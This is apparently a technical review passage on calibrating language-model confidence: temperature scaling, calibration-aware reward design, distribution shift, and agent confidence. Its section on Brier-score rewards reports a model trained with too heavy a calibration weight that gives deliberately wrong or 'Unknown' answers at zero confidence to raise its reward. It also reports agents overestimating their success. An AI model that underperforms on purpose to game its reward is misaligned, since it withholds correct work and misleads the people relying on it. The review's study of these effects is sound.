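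Kadavath and colleagues found the calibration that this reasoning predicts. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, assigned answer letters probabilities close to its accuracy across a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size but depended on the format, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made it worse.

Pretraining calibrates verbalised confidence much less well. Luo and colleagues asked the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, to state its confidence on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and its ECE was 0.57. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the confidence figures that people write, and those figures don't describe the model's own accuracy.

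### How later training disturbs it

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant with further training, much of it reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training raises the probability of answers like the high-scoring ones. The score may come from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks whether the answer is right.

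Suppose a pretrained agent is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose also that, over many such questions, its probabilities match how often each option is right. If it samples its answer from those probabilities, it is right 0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09² = 51 percent of the time. If it always picks the top option, it is right 67 percent of the time. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes the probability of "Canberra" towards 1. This makes the agent more accurate, but the probability now measures how likely the agent is to give that answer instead of how likely the answer is to be right.

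Training on human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which stops the probabilities from going all the way to 1. With the standard form of the penalty, the best response adds a term to each logit:

new logit = old logit + reward / λ

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Now imagine that the reward for each option is proportional to its old logit, say c times as large. This could happen roughly if raters tended to prefer the answers that the pretrained model already found likely. The new logits are then 1 + c/λ times the old ones, and dividing them by a temperature of 1 + c/λ restores the original probabilities exactly. Real rewards also depend on tone, length and much else, so a temperature can only undo part of the change.

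Kadavath and colleagues found that the answer probabilities of a model trained on human feedback were badly calibrated, but that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows a similar loss of calibration on exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 for the pretrained model to 0.074 after further training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that pretrained models are also well calibrated on the meanings of free-form answers, and that reinforcement learning breaks this calibration.

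Verbalised confidence suffers for a simpler reason. When the reward depends only on the answer, the confidence figure that the model writes afterwards doesn't affect the reward, so nothing in training makes it accurate. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B stated an average confidence of 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong. Luo and colleagues measured this on questions that their trained versions either all got right or all got wrong.

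### Fitted temperatures in 2026

*Safety-Flag* compared several confidence figures on the same set of about 1,400 posts, prompts and conversations from seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. For each item, six general-purpose models chose a letter and stated a confidence from 1 to 10. The paper then fitted one temperature per model to the letter probabilities.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of letter probability | ECE of verbalised confidence |
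| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.864 | 0.126 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.827 | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | 0.195 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.745 | 0.197 | 0.166 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.678 | 0.127 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.368 | 0.189 |

All six models were overconfident, with fitted temperatures from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. For every model, verbalised confidence had a lower ECE than letter probability before temperature scaling, but letter probability was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Scaling cut letter probability's ECE by a factor of at least 2.8, which would be enough to bring it below the ECE of verbalised confidence for five of the six models. This suggests choosing the confidence measure that best separates right answers from wrong ones, then calibrating it with a temperature.

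Llama's results also show that a good overall figure can hide overconfidence on one kind of item. The model flagged 85 percent of the harmless items, so it was right on only about 15 percent of them. Before the correction, its ECE was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. A temperature of 9.0 pulls all its confidence figures down towards 0.5, which suits a model that is right 54 percent of the time overall. But confidence cannot go below 0.5 when there are two options, so Llama remains badly overconfident on harmless items. An offset that favoured "do not flag" could fix this, but would also change the model's decisions.

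Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, found letter-type probabilities less useful. They asked 12 open-weight models whether one variable directly causes another, for example whether infection causes a positive test, and computed confidence from the logits of "yes" and "no". It was often close to 1.0 whether the model was right or wrong. When models accepted a causal link that ran in the wrong direction, they stated a confidence of at least 80 percent in 85 percent of cases. Agreement, either across five versions of the prompt or across different models, had better average calibration and discrimination, but the differences were not statistically significant. (Agreement across models is also not a self-belief, since no single agent holds it.)

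Probabilities that all round to 1.0 may still contain information. Log-odds of 10 and 7 correspond to probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.9991, which look the same on a chart and fall into the same bin. At T = 5 they become 0.88 and 0.80. Researchers who plan to fit a temperature should therefore save the logits rather than the rounded probabilities.

Luo and colleagues fitted the most extreme temperature, 47.9, to the verbalised confidence of a Qwen2.5-7B model answering four-option questions from medical licensing exams. They had trained the model with rewards for correctness only. Its stated confidence ranged from 0.5 to 1.0 before scaling and from about 0.50 to 0.62 afterwards.

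The temperature of 47.9 does reflect severe overconfidence, but much of its size comes from how the software handled a stated confidence of 1.0. At T = 47.9, a stated confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.52. To become 0.62, a confidence must start with log-odds of about 23, which means a probability less than one part in a billion below 1. The top of the range must therefore come from answers with a stated confidence of 1.0, which the software replaced with a number extremely close to 1. If it had used 0.99 instead, a temperature of about 9 would have taken those answers to the same 0.62. The value 47.9 is therefore not directly comparable with the 9.0 that Safety-Flag fitted to Llama's logits.

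Temperature scaling did not help the researchers reach their goal of finding a confidence threshold above which the model would be right at least 75 percent of the time. On the questions they used to set the threshold, the model was right only 66.6 percent of the time even when it stated its highest confidence. Temperature scaling changed that confidence to 0.62, but the same answers still had the highest confidence and were still right 66.6 percent of the time.

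### How one temperature can improve discrimination

When there are only two options, a temperature cannot change which of two answers has the higher confidence. But Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, found that fitting one temperature often improved discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination could change because they applied the temperature to every token before the model sampled its answers.

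For each question, they sampled ten answers and used a second, smaller model to group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Shylock" and "Shylock in The Merchant of Venice" count as one answer. The simplest of their seven confidence measures is the share of samples in the largest group. They fitted the temperature on about 60,000 questions with known answers, mainly by minimising the NLL of the tokens in the reference answers, and tested it on 2,000 others. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-7B with the largest-group measure. Calibration error is ECE with equal-mass bins, and AUROC measures how well the spread of the samples over the groups separates right answers from wrong ones.

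| Questions | Calibration error, T = 1 | Calibration error, fitted T | AUROC, T = 1 | AUROC, fitted T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.308 | 0.080 | 0.766 | 0.853 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 0.487 | 0.155 | 0.693 | 0.769 |
| SQuAD (answer is in a given passage) | 0.051 | 0.058 | 0.569 | 0.780 |

In a made-up example of how this can happen, an agent answers two questions, each with two possible answers, and gets one right and one wrong. The log-odds of its preferred answer are 6 on the question it gets right and 3 on the other, so at T = 1 the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.95. With ten samples per question, there is a 60 percent chance that all ten agree on both questions, which gives both answers the same confidence, 1.0. At T = 3 the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.73, and the chance of unanimity on both questions is about 1 percent. The chance that the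 right answer has the higher agreement, counting a tie as half, rises from 0.68 to 0.80. The higher temperature keeps the order of the probabilities, but ten samples are much more likely to show the difference between 0.88 and 0.73 than the one between 0.998 and 0.95.

Real answers have many tokens and many possible alternatives, and with more than two options, a temperature can also change the order of the underlying probabilities. It can change which group is largest, and therefore which answer the model gives, so temperature scaling is no longer guaranteed to leave accuracy unchanged.

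The single temperature also beat more flexible corrections in most comparisons. One of these used an added network layer to compute a separate temperature for each token. It reached a much lower error during fitting but did worse on new questions. Unlike a single temperature, the layer could treat tokens differently, and Lamb and colleagues think it learned to adjust common words and punctuation, which make up most of the tokens but carry little of the meaning.

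The fitted temperature did not do better in every case. For Llama on Natural Questions, one of the seven measures had an AUROC of 0.71 with the fitted temperature and 0.74 with a fixed setting of 0.5 taken from earlier work. The results for that fixed setting are puzzling because the models were less overconfident at 0.5 than at 1, although dividing logits by 0.5 should make a model more confident. The comparison between the fitted temperature and T = 1 is easier to interpret.

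### Training a model to state its confidence

A developer can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately instead of correcting that confidence afterwards. The reward can include a proper score such as the Brier score, with the sign reversed so that higher is better, but using a proper score alone fails badly. A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the Brier score alone or NLL alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions.

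The usual remedy is to add a point for a right answer:

reward = (1 if right, otherwise 0) − k × (stated confidence − outcome)²

The number k sets the weight of the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is p − k × p(1 − p). For k = 1 this equals p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For k = 2 it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model does better on these hard questions by answering wrongly on purpose.

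Tan and colleagues observed this behaviour. The table shows, by difficulty, the percentage of right answers on questions from which they had removed some of the evidence.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and Brier score, k = 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and Brier score, k = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |

With k = 2, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy dropped to zero on one set of difficult mathematics problems but hardly changed on an easier set. Even k = 1 slightly lowered accuracy on the hardest problems in the difficult set, from 41.9 percent to 39.8, but the model's confidence was far closer to its accuracy than after training for correctness only.

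Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward by asking when a model should abstain. They first gave the model a threshold t in the prompt and used an equivalent of Terven and colleagues' scoring rule, in which a right answer earns one point and a mistake loses t / (1 − t). The model learned to abstain more often but mostly ignored the threshold, and it abstained too much even when mistakes carried no penalty. They then had the model state a confidence c and treated it as abstaining at every threshold above c. They rescaled the points to a fixed range and averaged them over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which gives a reward of 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. This is the reward above with k = 1, so rewarding good decisions about abstaining across all thresholds amounts to rewarding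 accuracy and calibration together.

A proper score also rewards discrimination, but in practice the gain can be small. Luo and colleagues compared three rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that require combining several facts. The first rewarded only correctness, and the second added the Brier score with k = 1. Under the third, which is their own method, a right answer earns more and a wrong one loses more the higher its confidence ranks among all the answers in the batch.

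| Training | ECE | Average error rate of retained answers | Accuracy of the most confident 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.57 | 0.60 | 46.0% |
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.05 | 0.51 | 53.5% |
| Ranking | 0.24 | 0.44 | 66.0% |

The third column shows the error rate among the answers that remain after discarding the least confident ones, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Training with the Brier score removed nearly all of the calibration error but improved the ranking only modestly. On questions that the differently trained versions all got right or all got wrong, the Brier-trained model's average confidence was 0.45 when right and 0.39 when wrong. The model trained on ranking averaged 0.89 and 0.52. It separates right answers from wrong ones much better but is more overconfident. Fitting a temperature afterwards could reduce this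 overconfidence without harming the model's good ranking.

Calibration learned through rewards can also fail outside the training material. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the untrained model was about 92 percent accurate, with an ECE of 0.01. After training with the Brier score, its ECE was 0.40, although its accuracy had barely changed. In training it had seen many questions with missing evidence, on which low confidence was appropriate, and it seems to have carried that low confidence over to easy questions. A temperature is quicker to correct in such a case, because fitting a new one takes seconds, while each of these training runs took about 60 hours on four high-end graphics processors.

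### Working without logits

Many users can reach a model only through a company's interface, which may not reveal token probabilities. OpenAI doesn't provide them for GPT-5.4-mini, so *Safety-Flag* could record only the model's decisions and verbalised confidence. It does provide them for the older GPT-4.1-mini, whose letter probabilities had an ECE of 0.146 with an accuracy of 84.7 percent. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 0.99.

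Such a user can still ask for a stated confidence, convert it to log-odds and fit a temperature on a few hundred questions with known answers. If the model gives only a handful of different figures, it is simpler to replace each with the accuracy observed at that figure, which also avoids the infinite log-odds of 100 percent. The user can also measure agreement among repeated answers, or estimate P(True) by asking several times whether an answer is true and taking the fraction of yes replies.

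Whether agreement is worth the extra sampling appears to depend on the task. In Safety-Flag, agreement among five answers ranked errors less well than the letter probability did. This is unsurprising for a single choice between two letters, because repeated sampling only roughly estimates a probability that the logits already contain. On Luo and colleagues' questions, the model has to reason before it answers, and different samples can follow different lines of reasoning. There, the model trained only for correctness had an average error rate among retained answers of 0.56 with its verbalised confidence and 0.37 with agreement among eight answers. That is better than the 0.44 that training on ranking achieved with verbalised confidence. Agreement also required no training in stating confidence, but it takes eight answers per question instead of one.

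Developers often publish no calibration results, so independent tests of verbalised confidence are one of the few public sources of calibration figures for large commercial models. Wu and colleagues compared their trained model, which has only 4 billion parameters, with leading models from 2025. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, their model had a calibration error similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it answered far fewer questions correctly.

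One experiment on hard competition mathematics measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when a model used its confidence to decide when to abstain. The improvement was 0.806 on a logarithmic scale for the small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. The measure compares each model with its own results when it answers everything, and a model that makes more mistakes has more to gain from abstaining, so the larger improvement does not mean the small model is more reliable.

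## Why a temperature fitted on one task can fail on another

A developer fits a temperature to past answers and applies it to future ones. This works if the future questions resemble the calibration set, so that answers with a given confidence are right as often as before. It can fail if either the questions or the agent changes.

### One confidence, two accuracies

Suppose an agent answers 100 geography questions and 100 chemistry questions, each with two options, and its confidence is 0.9 every time. It gets 90 right in geography but only 50 in chemistry, so its overall accuracy is 0.70. Fitting one temperature to all 200 answers gives 2.59, which lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.70.

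| Questions | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2.59 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geography | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Chemistry | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The pooled ECE falls from 0.20 to zero. But the agent is now underconfident in geography, where it was perfectly calibrated before, and still overconfident in chemistry. The ECE within each subject is now 0.20, the same as the average of the two before the correction. The Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21 because it squares each gap, so two gaps of 0.20 add less to it than one gap of 0.40.

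The pooled result also depends on the mix of questions. If 90 percent of future questions are about chemistry, the agent's accuracy drops to 0.54 while its confidence stays at 0.70.

Yan and Guo (2026) report a case of this in *Chinese Decision*. They trained language models to choose among listed options and fitted one temperature to each model. For their smallest model, a temperature of 1.108 lowered the pooled ECE from 0.0107 to 0.0028. ECE also fell on general and legal questions, but it rose from 0.0017 to 0.0113 on medical questions and from 0.0150 to 0.0306 on financial ones. The model had been overconfident mainly on general and legal questions, and the correction made it underconfident in medicine and finance. These opposite errors cancelled when the fields were pooled, so the pooled ECE was lower than the ECE in any of the four fields. The errors are small here, but the pooled ECE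 would not reveal larger ones either. Yan and Guo recommend reporting ECE for each field and fitting separate temperatures when the field of a question is known.

### Two benchmarks, two temperatures

The differences can be far larger when a model states its confidence in words. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven open-weight models for an answer letter and a confidence figure. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. For each model and benchmark, Shen chose the temperature with the lowest ECE on 200 questions and tested it on the rest.

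| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE before | Fitted T | ECE after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC | 0.879 | 0.043 | 0.97 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.692 | 0.211 | 8.94 | 0.080 |
| Gemma3-4B | ARC | 0.726 | 0.224 | 3.24 | 0.038 |
| Gemma3-4B | TruthfulQA | 0.412 | 0.541 | 57.8 | 0.104 |

Shen's explanation is that stated confidence hardly changes while accuracy does. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both benchmarks, but accuracy ranged from 22 to 92 percent. The temperature therefore has to correct for nearly the whole difference in accuracy, as in the geography and chemistry example. Larger models were better calibrated because their higher accuracy was closer to the nearly constant stated confidence.

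The fitted temperatures exaggerate the contrast. Qwen's average confidence on TruthfulQA was at most about 0.90, since it cannot exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, and a temperature of about 2.7 would lower 0.90 to 0.69. Answers with a stated confidence of 100 percent probably account for much of the rest of the fitted temperature, as they did for the 47.9 that Luo and colleagues fitted. Gemma's accuracy on TruthfulQA was below one half, and when the only options are "right" and "wrong", no temperature can bring a confidence from above one half to below it. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark reached Shen's search limit of 100 for this reason. The exact value hardly matters at such high temperatures, because a stated confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.513 at T = 57.8 and 0.507 at T = 100.

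Shen also had to fix TruthfulQA before using it. In the version tested, the right option always came first, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100 percent. A temperature fitted to those answers would have measured the model's tendency to choose the first option. Shen shuffled the options, which reduced the score for always choosing A to about 25 percent.

Fitting a separate temperature for each benchmark barely reduced the calibration error. In the 14 combinations of model and benchmark that stayed below the search limit, the average ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature, 0.155 with one per benchmark, and 0.072 with one for each model on each benchmark. Shen concludes that knowing the model halves the error, but the comparison does not include one temperature per model shared across both benchmarks. The large differences within Qwen and Gemma suggest that this would not be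 enough either.

A confidence threshold chosen on one task can also allow too many errors on another. For five models, Shen took thresholds that kept the error rate on ARC within 20 percent and applied them to TruthfulQA. Every model exceeded the limit, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. Fitting a separate temperature to each benchmark reduced the excess for Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points to 0.9. Llama-3.1-8B remained about 30 points over because its confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

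### When the questions drift

Even when the task stays the same, the inputs can change gradually. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any such difference between past and future data. In an early large study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) fitted temperatures on clean pictures and tested the classifiers on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. With temperature scaling, ECE was low for mild distortions but rose sharply for strong ones.

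On ImageNet, the median ECE over all the distortions was 0.102 without correction, 0.072 with temperature scaling, and 0.032 with an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks. Temperature scaling thus helped, but corrected too little. On corrupted data about online advertisements, it made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes that occur when a classifier is in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore studied natural changes, such as a new mammography scanner or a different stain on tissue slides. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. For a single model, the most effective remedy was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten images already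 there. Plain temperature scaling with these extra pictures did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data.

A likely reason is that a texture has no right answer among the options, so including textures favours a higher temperature. This suits unfamiliar pictures, on which the classifier makes more mistakes, but it also makes the classifier less confident on familiar ones, which fits the finding that calibration on the original kind of data often got worse. The extra pictures did not help ensembles, which did better under shift when each network had its own ordinary temperature before averaging. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch.

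Corrections for language models can carry over to similar questions. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a learned correction on question sets it wasn't fitted on, and ECE still fell by about 14 percentage points on average. The correction transferred fairly well between TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, but less well to or from PopQA, another set of factual questions. Fitting the correction on the target questions worked better.

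### When the agent changes

A temperature can also stop fitting while the questions stay the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied self-improvement, in which a model answers a question, criticises its answer and revises it over several rounds. On MMLU, they tested a small Llama chat model and a small version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model. Overconfidence tended to grow over the rounds, and answers given with high confidence became less accurate. Huang and colleagues link this to language models' known tendency to favour their own text.

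Suppose an agent gives its first answers with 0.95 confidence and is right 80 percent of the time. A fitted temperature of 2.12 lowers the confidence to 0.80. After five rounds of revision, the agent's confidence is 0.99 but its accuracy is still 80 percent. The old temperature lowers 0.99 only to 0.90, and the agent now needs a temperature of 3.3 to reach 0.80.

Huang and colleagues tried correcting confidence before the rounds, after each round and once at the end. They write in the abstract that correcting after each round worked best, but their results and conclusion favour a single correction at the end. For the Llama chat model, correcting only at the start led to a higher ECE than no correction. One would expect this if the correction fits the agent's first answers but not its later ones.

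Most of these experiments changed the text given to the model but not its weights. A temperature is therefore specific to both the model and the way it is used. Mattei and Loureiro note that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, can also damage its calibration, so switching it on is a reason to fit the temperature again.

When training does change the weights, it can have a large effect on one kind of question that a developer would miss by checking only overall accuracy. During one of Yan and Guo's training runs, accuracy on questions about a product catalogue fell from 75 to 30 percent, while accuracy on all general questions fell by less than one point.

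A test of 50 new questions can reveal a gap of 0.20 between confidence and accuracy. If an agent reports a confidence of 0.70 on each question and gets 25 right, its accuracy is 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.07. The gap is nearly three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### What a varying temperature can add

One fix is to let the temperature vary between tasks. In the geography and chemistry example, the agent could keep T = 1 for geography and use a very high temperature for chemistry. Its confidence would then be 0.9 in geography and very close to 0.5 in chemistry, matching its accuracy in both.

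Using two temperatures also improves discrimination. When all 200 answers have a confidence of 0.9, AUROC is 0.5. There are 8,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. With two temperatures, the right answer has the higher confidence in 4,500 of them, the wrong answer does in 500, and the other 3,400 are ties, so AUROC rises to 0.74. A single temperature could not have raised AUROC, because all 200 answers would still have had the same confidence.

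The improvement comes entirely from knowing the subject of each question. Within geography and within chemistry, confidence is still constant and AUROC still 0.5. Choosing the wrong temperatures can also do harm, and swapping the two in this example would lower AUROC to 0.26. Methods that predict a temperature therefore depend on whether the question or the model's internal activity contains information about how often the model will be right.

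### A temperature for each token

*Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) predicts a separate temperature for each picture in image classification. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts one for each token that a language model produces. An added network layer takes the model's last-layer hidden states, the numbers from which the model computes its logits, and turns them into one positive number per token. That number rescales all the logits for the token, so the order of the possible next tokens stays the same.

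Only the added layer learns. It trains on general instructions paired with good answers, and its loss depends on whether the model's top token matches the next token in the answer:

- if it matches, loss = −(1 − α) × log(probability of the right token)
- if it does not, loss = −α × average of log(probability) over the whole vocabulary

The second line pushes the probabilities towards equality, and α sets its weight. Ordinary NLL can do the opposite when the model is wrong. Suppose the wrong token has a probability of 0.30, the right one has 0.28, and 42 others have 0.01 each. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the right token to 0.45, which improves NLL, but it also raises the wrong token to 0.52, so the model becomes more confident in its mistake.

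The table gives the ECE of Llama-2-7B-Chat on three sets of questions that were not used for fitting.

| Questions | Uncorrected | Single T | T for each token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |

Part of the improvement comes from the new loss. The single temperature was fitted with ordinary NLL. When Xie and colleagues trained their layer with two more conventional losses, its ECE on MMLU was 0.226 and 0.149. The method needs no labelled answers from the new task, but it needs access to hidden states and a large set of instructions with good answers. An ECE of 0.197 on TruthfulQA is still high.

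This same token-by-token method did worse than a single temperature in most of Lamb and colleagues' comparisons. The two results are compatible. Lamb and colleagues fitted every correction separately for each dataset, so the single temperature already suited the task. Xie and colleagues fitted both corrections on unrelated instructions, which is when a single temperature works worst.

### A temperature for each new task

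An agent with a new task often has many questions but no correct answers to check against. Yu, Bates and colleagues used differences between several known domains to make calibration more robust in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022). In *Thermometer* (2024), Shen, Das and colleagues trained a small network to predict the temperature a language model needs on an unseen task.

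The training data are labelled questions from many tasks. For each task, the network reads the language model's internal representation of every question, outputs a temperature for each, and averages them:

T for the task = (1/N) × Σₙ network(representation of question n)

Training adjusts the network to lower the NLL of the right answers at these temperatures, while mildly favoring values near 1. For a new task, the developer needs only the questions. The network computes one temperature from them, and the language model stays unchanged.

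Shen and colleagues tested Llama-2-Chat 7B on the 57 subjects of MMLU, each time training on 56 and predicting the temperature for the remaining one.

| Correction | Average ECE |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.260 |
| One temperature from the other 56 subjects | 0.119 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 |
| Temperature fitted on the subject's own labels | 0.062 |

Thermometer lowered ECE in all 57 subjects. It did better than ordinary fitting when the new subject had fewer than about 30 labelled questions, so labels become worth collecting at around that number. Using one temperature averaged over a task's questions worked slightly better than giving each question its own. A network trained on the 7B model improved the calibration of the 13B and 70B models in the same family, which saves computation.

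Thermometer needs labelled data from a range of tasks, and its results improved most as the number of training tasks rose from five to ten. The MMLU subjects all have the same format, which makes it easier to predict a temperature for a new subject. On 23 more varied tasks from BIG-bench, Thermometer did not beat a single shared temperature by more than the margin of error. Unlabelled questions also can't reveal every cause of overconfidence. If the language model represents two tasks similarly but one is full of popular misconceptions, Thermometer will predict similar temperatures for both.

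### Retraining the model along with the correction

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, retrain the model so that it stays calibrated across tasks. Their method, CALM, uses bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. The inner problem adjusts the model's weights to lower NLL on labelled training questions. The outer problem adjusts a multiplier and an offset for each token's logit to raise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions.

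Solving the inner problem completely after each outer step would take too much computation. CALM instead takes a few trial steps on the weights and measures how much the training loss falls. A large fall means the current weights are far from the inner solution, so CALM corrects them while continuing to raise entropy. The held-out questions need no labels.

The table gives ECE on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three other tests. The second and fourth columns of figures use corrections fitted on general instructions, and the third uses a temperature fitted on the same kind of multiple-choice questions.

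| Model | Uncorrected | T from instructions | T from similar questions | CALM from instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 |

A temperature transferred from the wrong kind of data made calibration worse for two of the four models. CALM improved calibration for all four, though the transferred temperature did better on OLMo. A temperature fitted on similar questions gave the lowest ECE for every model, so CALM is mainly useful when no similar questions with known answers are available.

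Unlike a temperature, CALM can change the model's answers. Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8 to 51.6 percent, and Llama's average score on five general language tests fell from 72.8 to 67.0. Results for these two models also varied considerably between training runs.

Raising entropy makes a model less confident whether or not it was overconfident. Jin and colleagues chose this goal because models trained on human preferences are usually overconfident, but on a task where a model is underconfident, raising entropy would make its calibration worse. They also selected the training settings by ECE, which requires labelled answers even though the entropy step does not. Since CALM changes the weights, a developer who had already fitted a temperature to the original model would have to fit it again.

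## Confidence in agents that work in many steps

An agent may take dozens of steps to fix a bug or research a question. The beliefs that matter then are "I will complete this task" and, afterwards, "I have completed it". They are harder to calibrate than a belief about one answer, because small errors build up over the steps and each long run gives only one success or failure to learn from.

### One result after many steps

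Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each step right with probability 0.98. If the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of success is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. If the agent reported its confidence in the last step as its confidence in the whole task, it would state 0.98 but fail about a third of the time.

Small miscalibration grows in the same way. The table shows an agent that believes it gets each step right with probability 0.99 when the true probability is 0.98. The last column gives the temperature that would correct its estimate.

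| Steps | Real chance of success | Agent's estimate | T needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.18 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 2.15 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.61 | none |

At 50 steps, no temperature can correct the estimate, because the estimate would have to cross one half and temperature scaling cannot move it that far. The right temperature also depends on task length, so a single temperature fitted to a mixture of long and short tasks will be wrong for many of them.

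The steps in a real task are not independent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) points out that an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, can spoil everything that follows and leave the agent highly confident in a wrong result. An agent can also notice and repair its mistakes, and repairing half of them would raise its chance of finishing 20 steps from 0.67 to 0.82. Multiplying step probabilities therefore gives only a rough estimate, and a developer still needs a record of how whole tasks turned out.

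A record of graded runs takes a lot of work to build, because every entry requires a complete run and someone to grade it. Zhang and colleagues used at most 500 tasks from each benchmark, and only 165 from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. If an agent succeeds on two thirds of 165 tasks, the 95 percent interval for its success rate extends about 0.07 on either side of the estimate. Dividing the tasks into bins leaves fewer tasks in each, which usually makes the intervals wider.

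### Estimates before and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77 percent chance of success but succeeded only 22 percent of the time. Temperature scaling cannot lower a 77 percent prediction below 50 percent, so these agents also need an offset.

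The agent's estimates before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than its reviews of the finished work, although it knew less beforehand. The differences were not always significant. The reviews may have done worse because language models tend to favour their own text, a tendency that Huang and colleagues linked to growing confidence over rounds of revision. Asking the agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, gave the best calibration.

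For open-ended work, an agent can also misjudge what counts as success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes an experiment that gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to pursue the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. One recurring failure was poor judgment about the standard for publishable research. An agent that treats working code as success may be badly overconfident about its paper even if it is well calibrated about its code.

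### Search engines and code interpreters

Much of what an agent believes about its progress comes from its tools. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares web search with a code interpreter, using the small model Qwen2.5-3B. It tests the model without a tool, with a prompt telling it to use one, and after reinforcement learning in using it. The table gives the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

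| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
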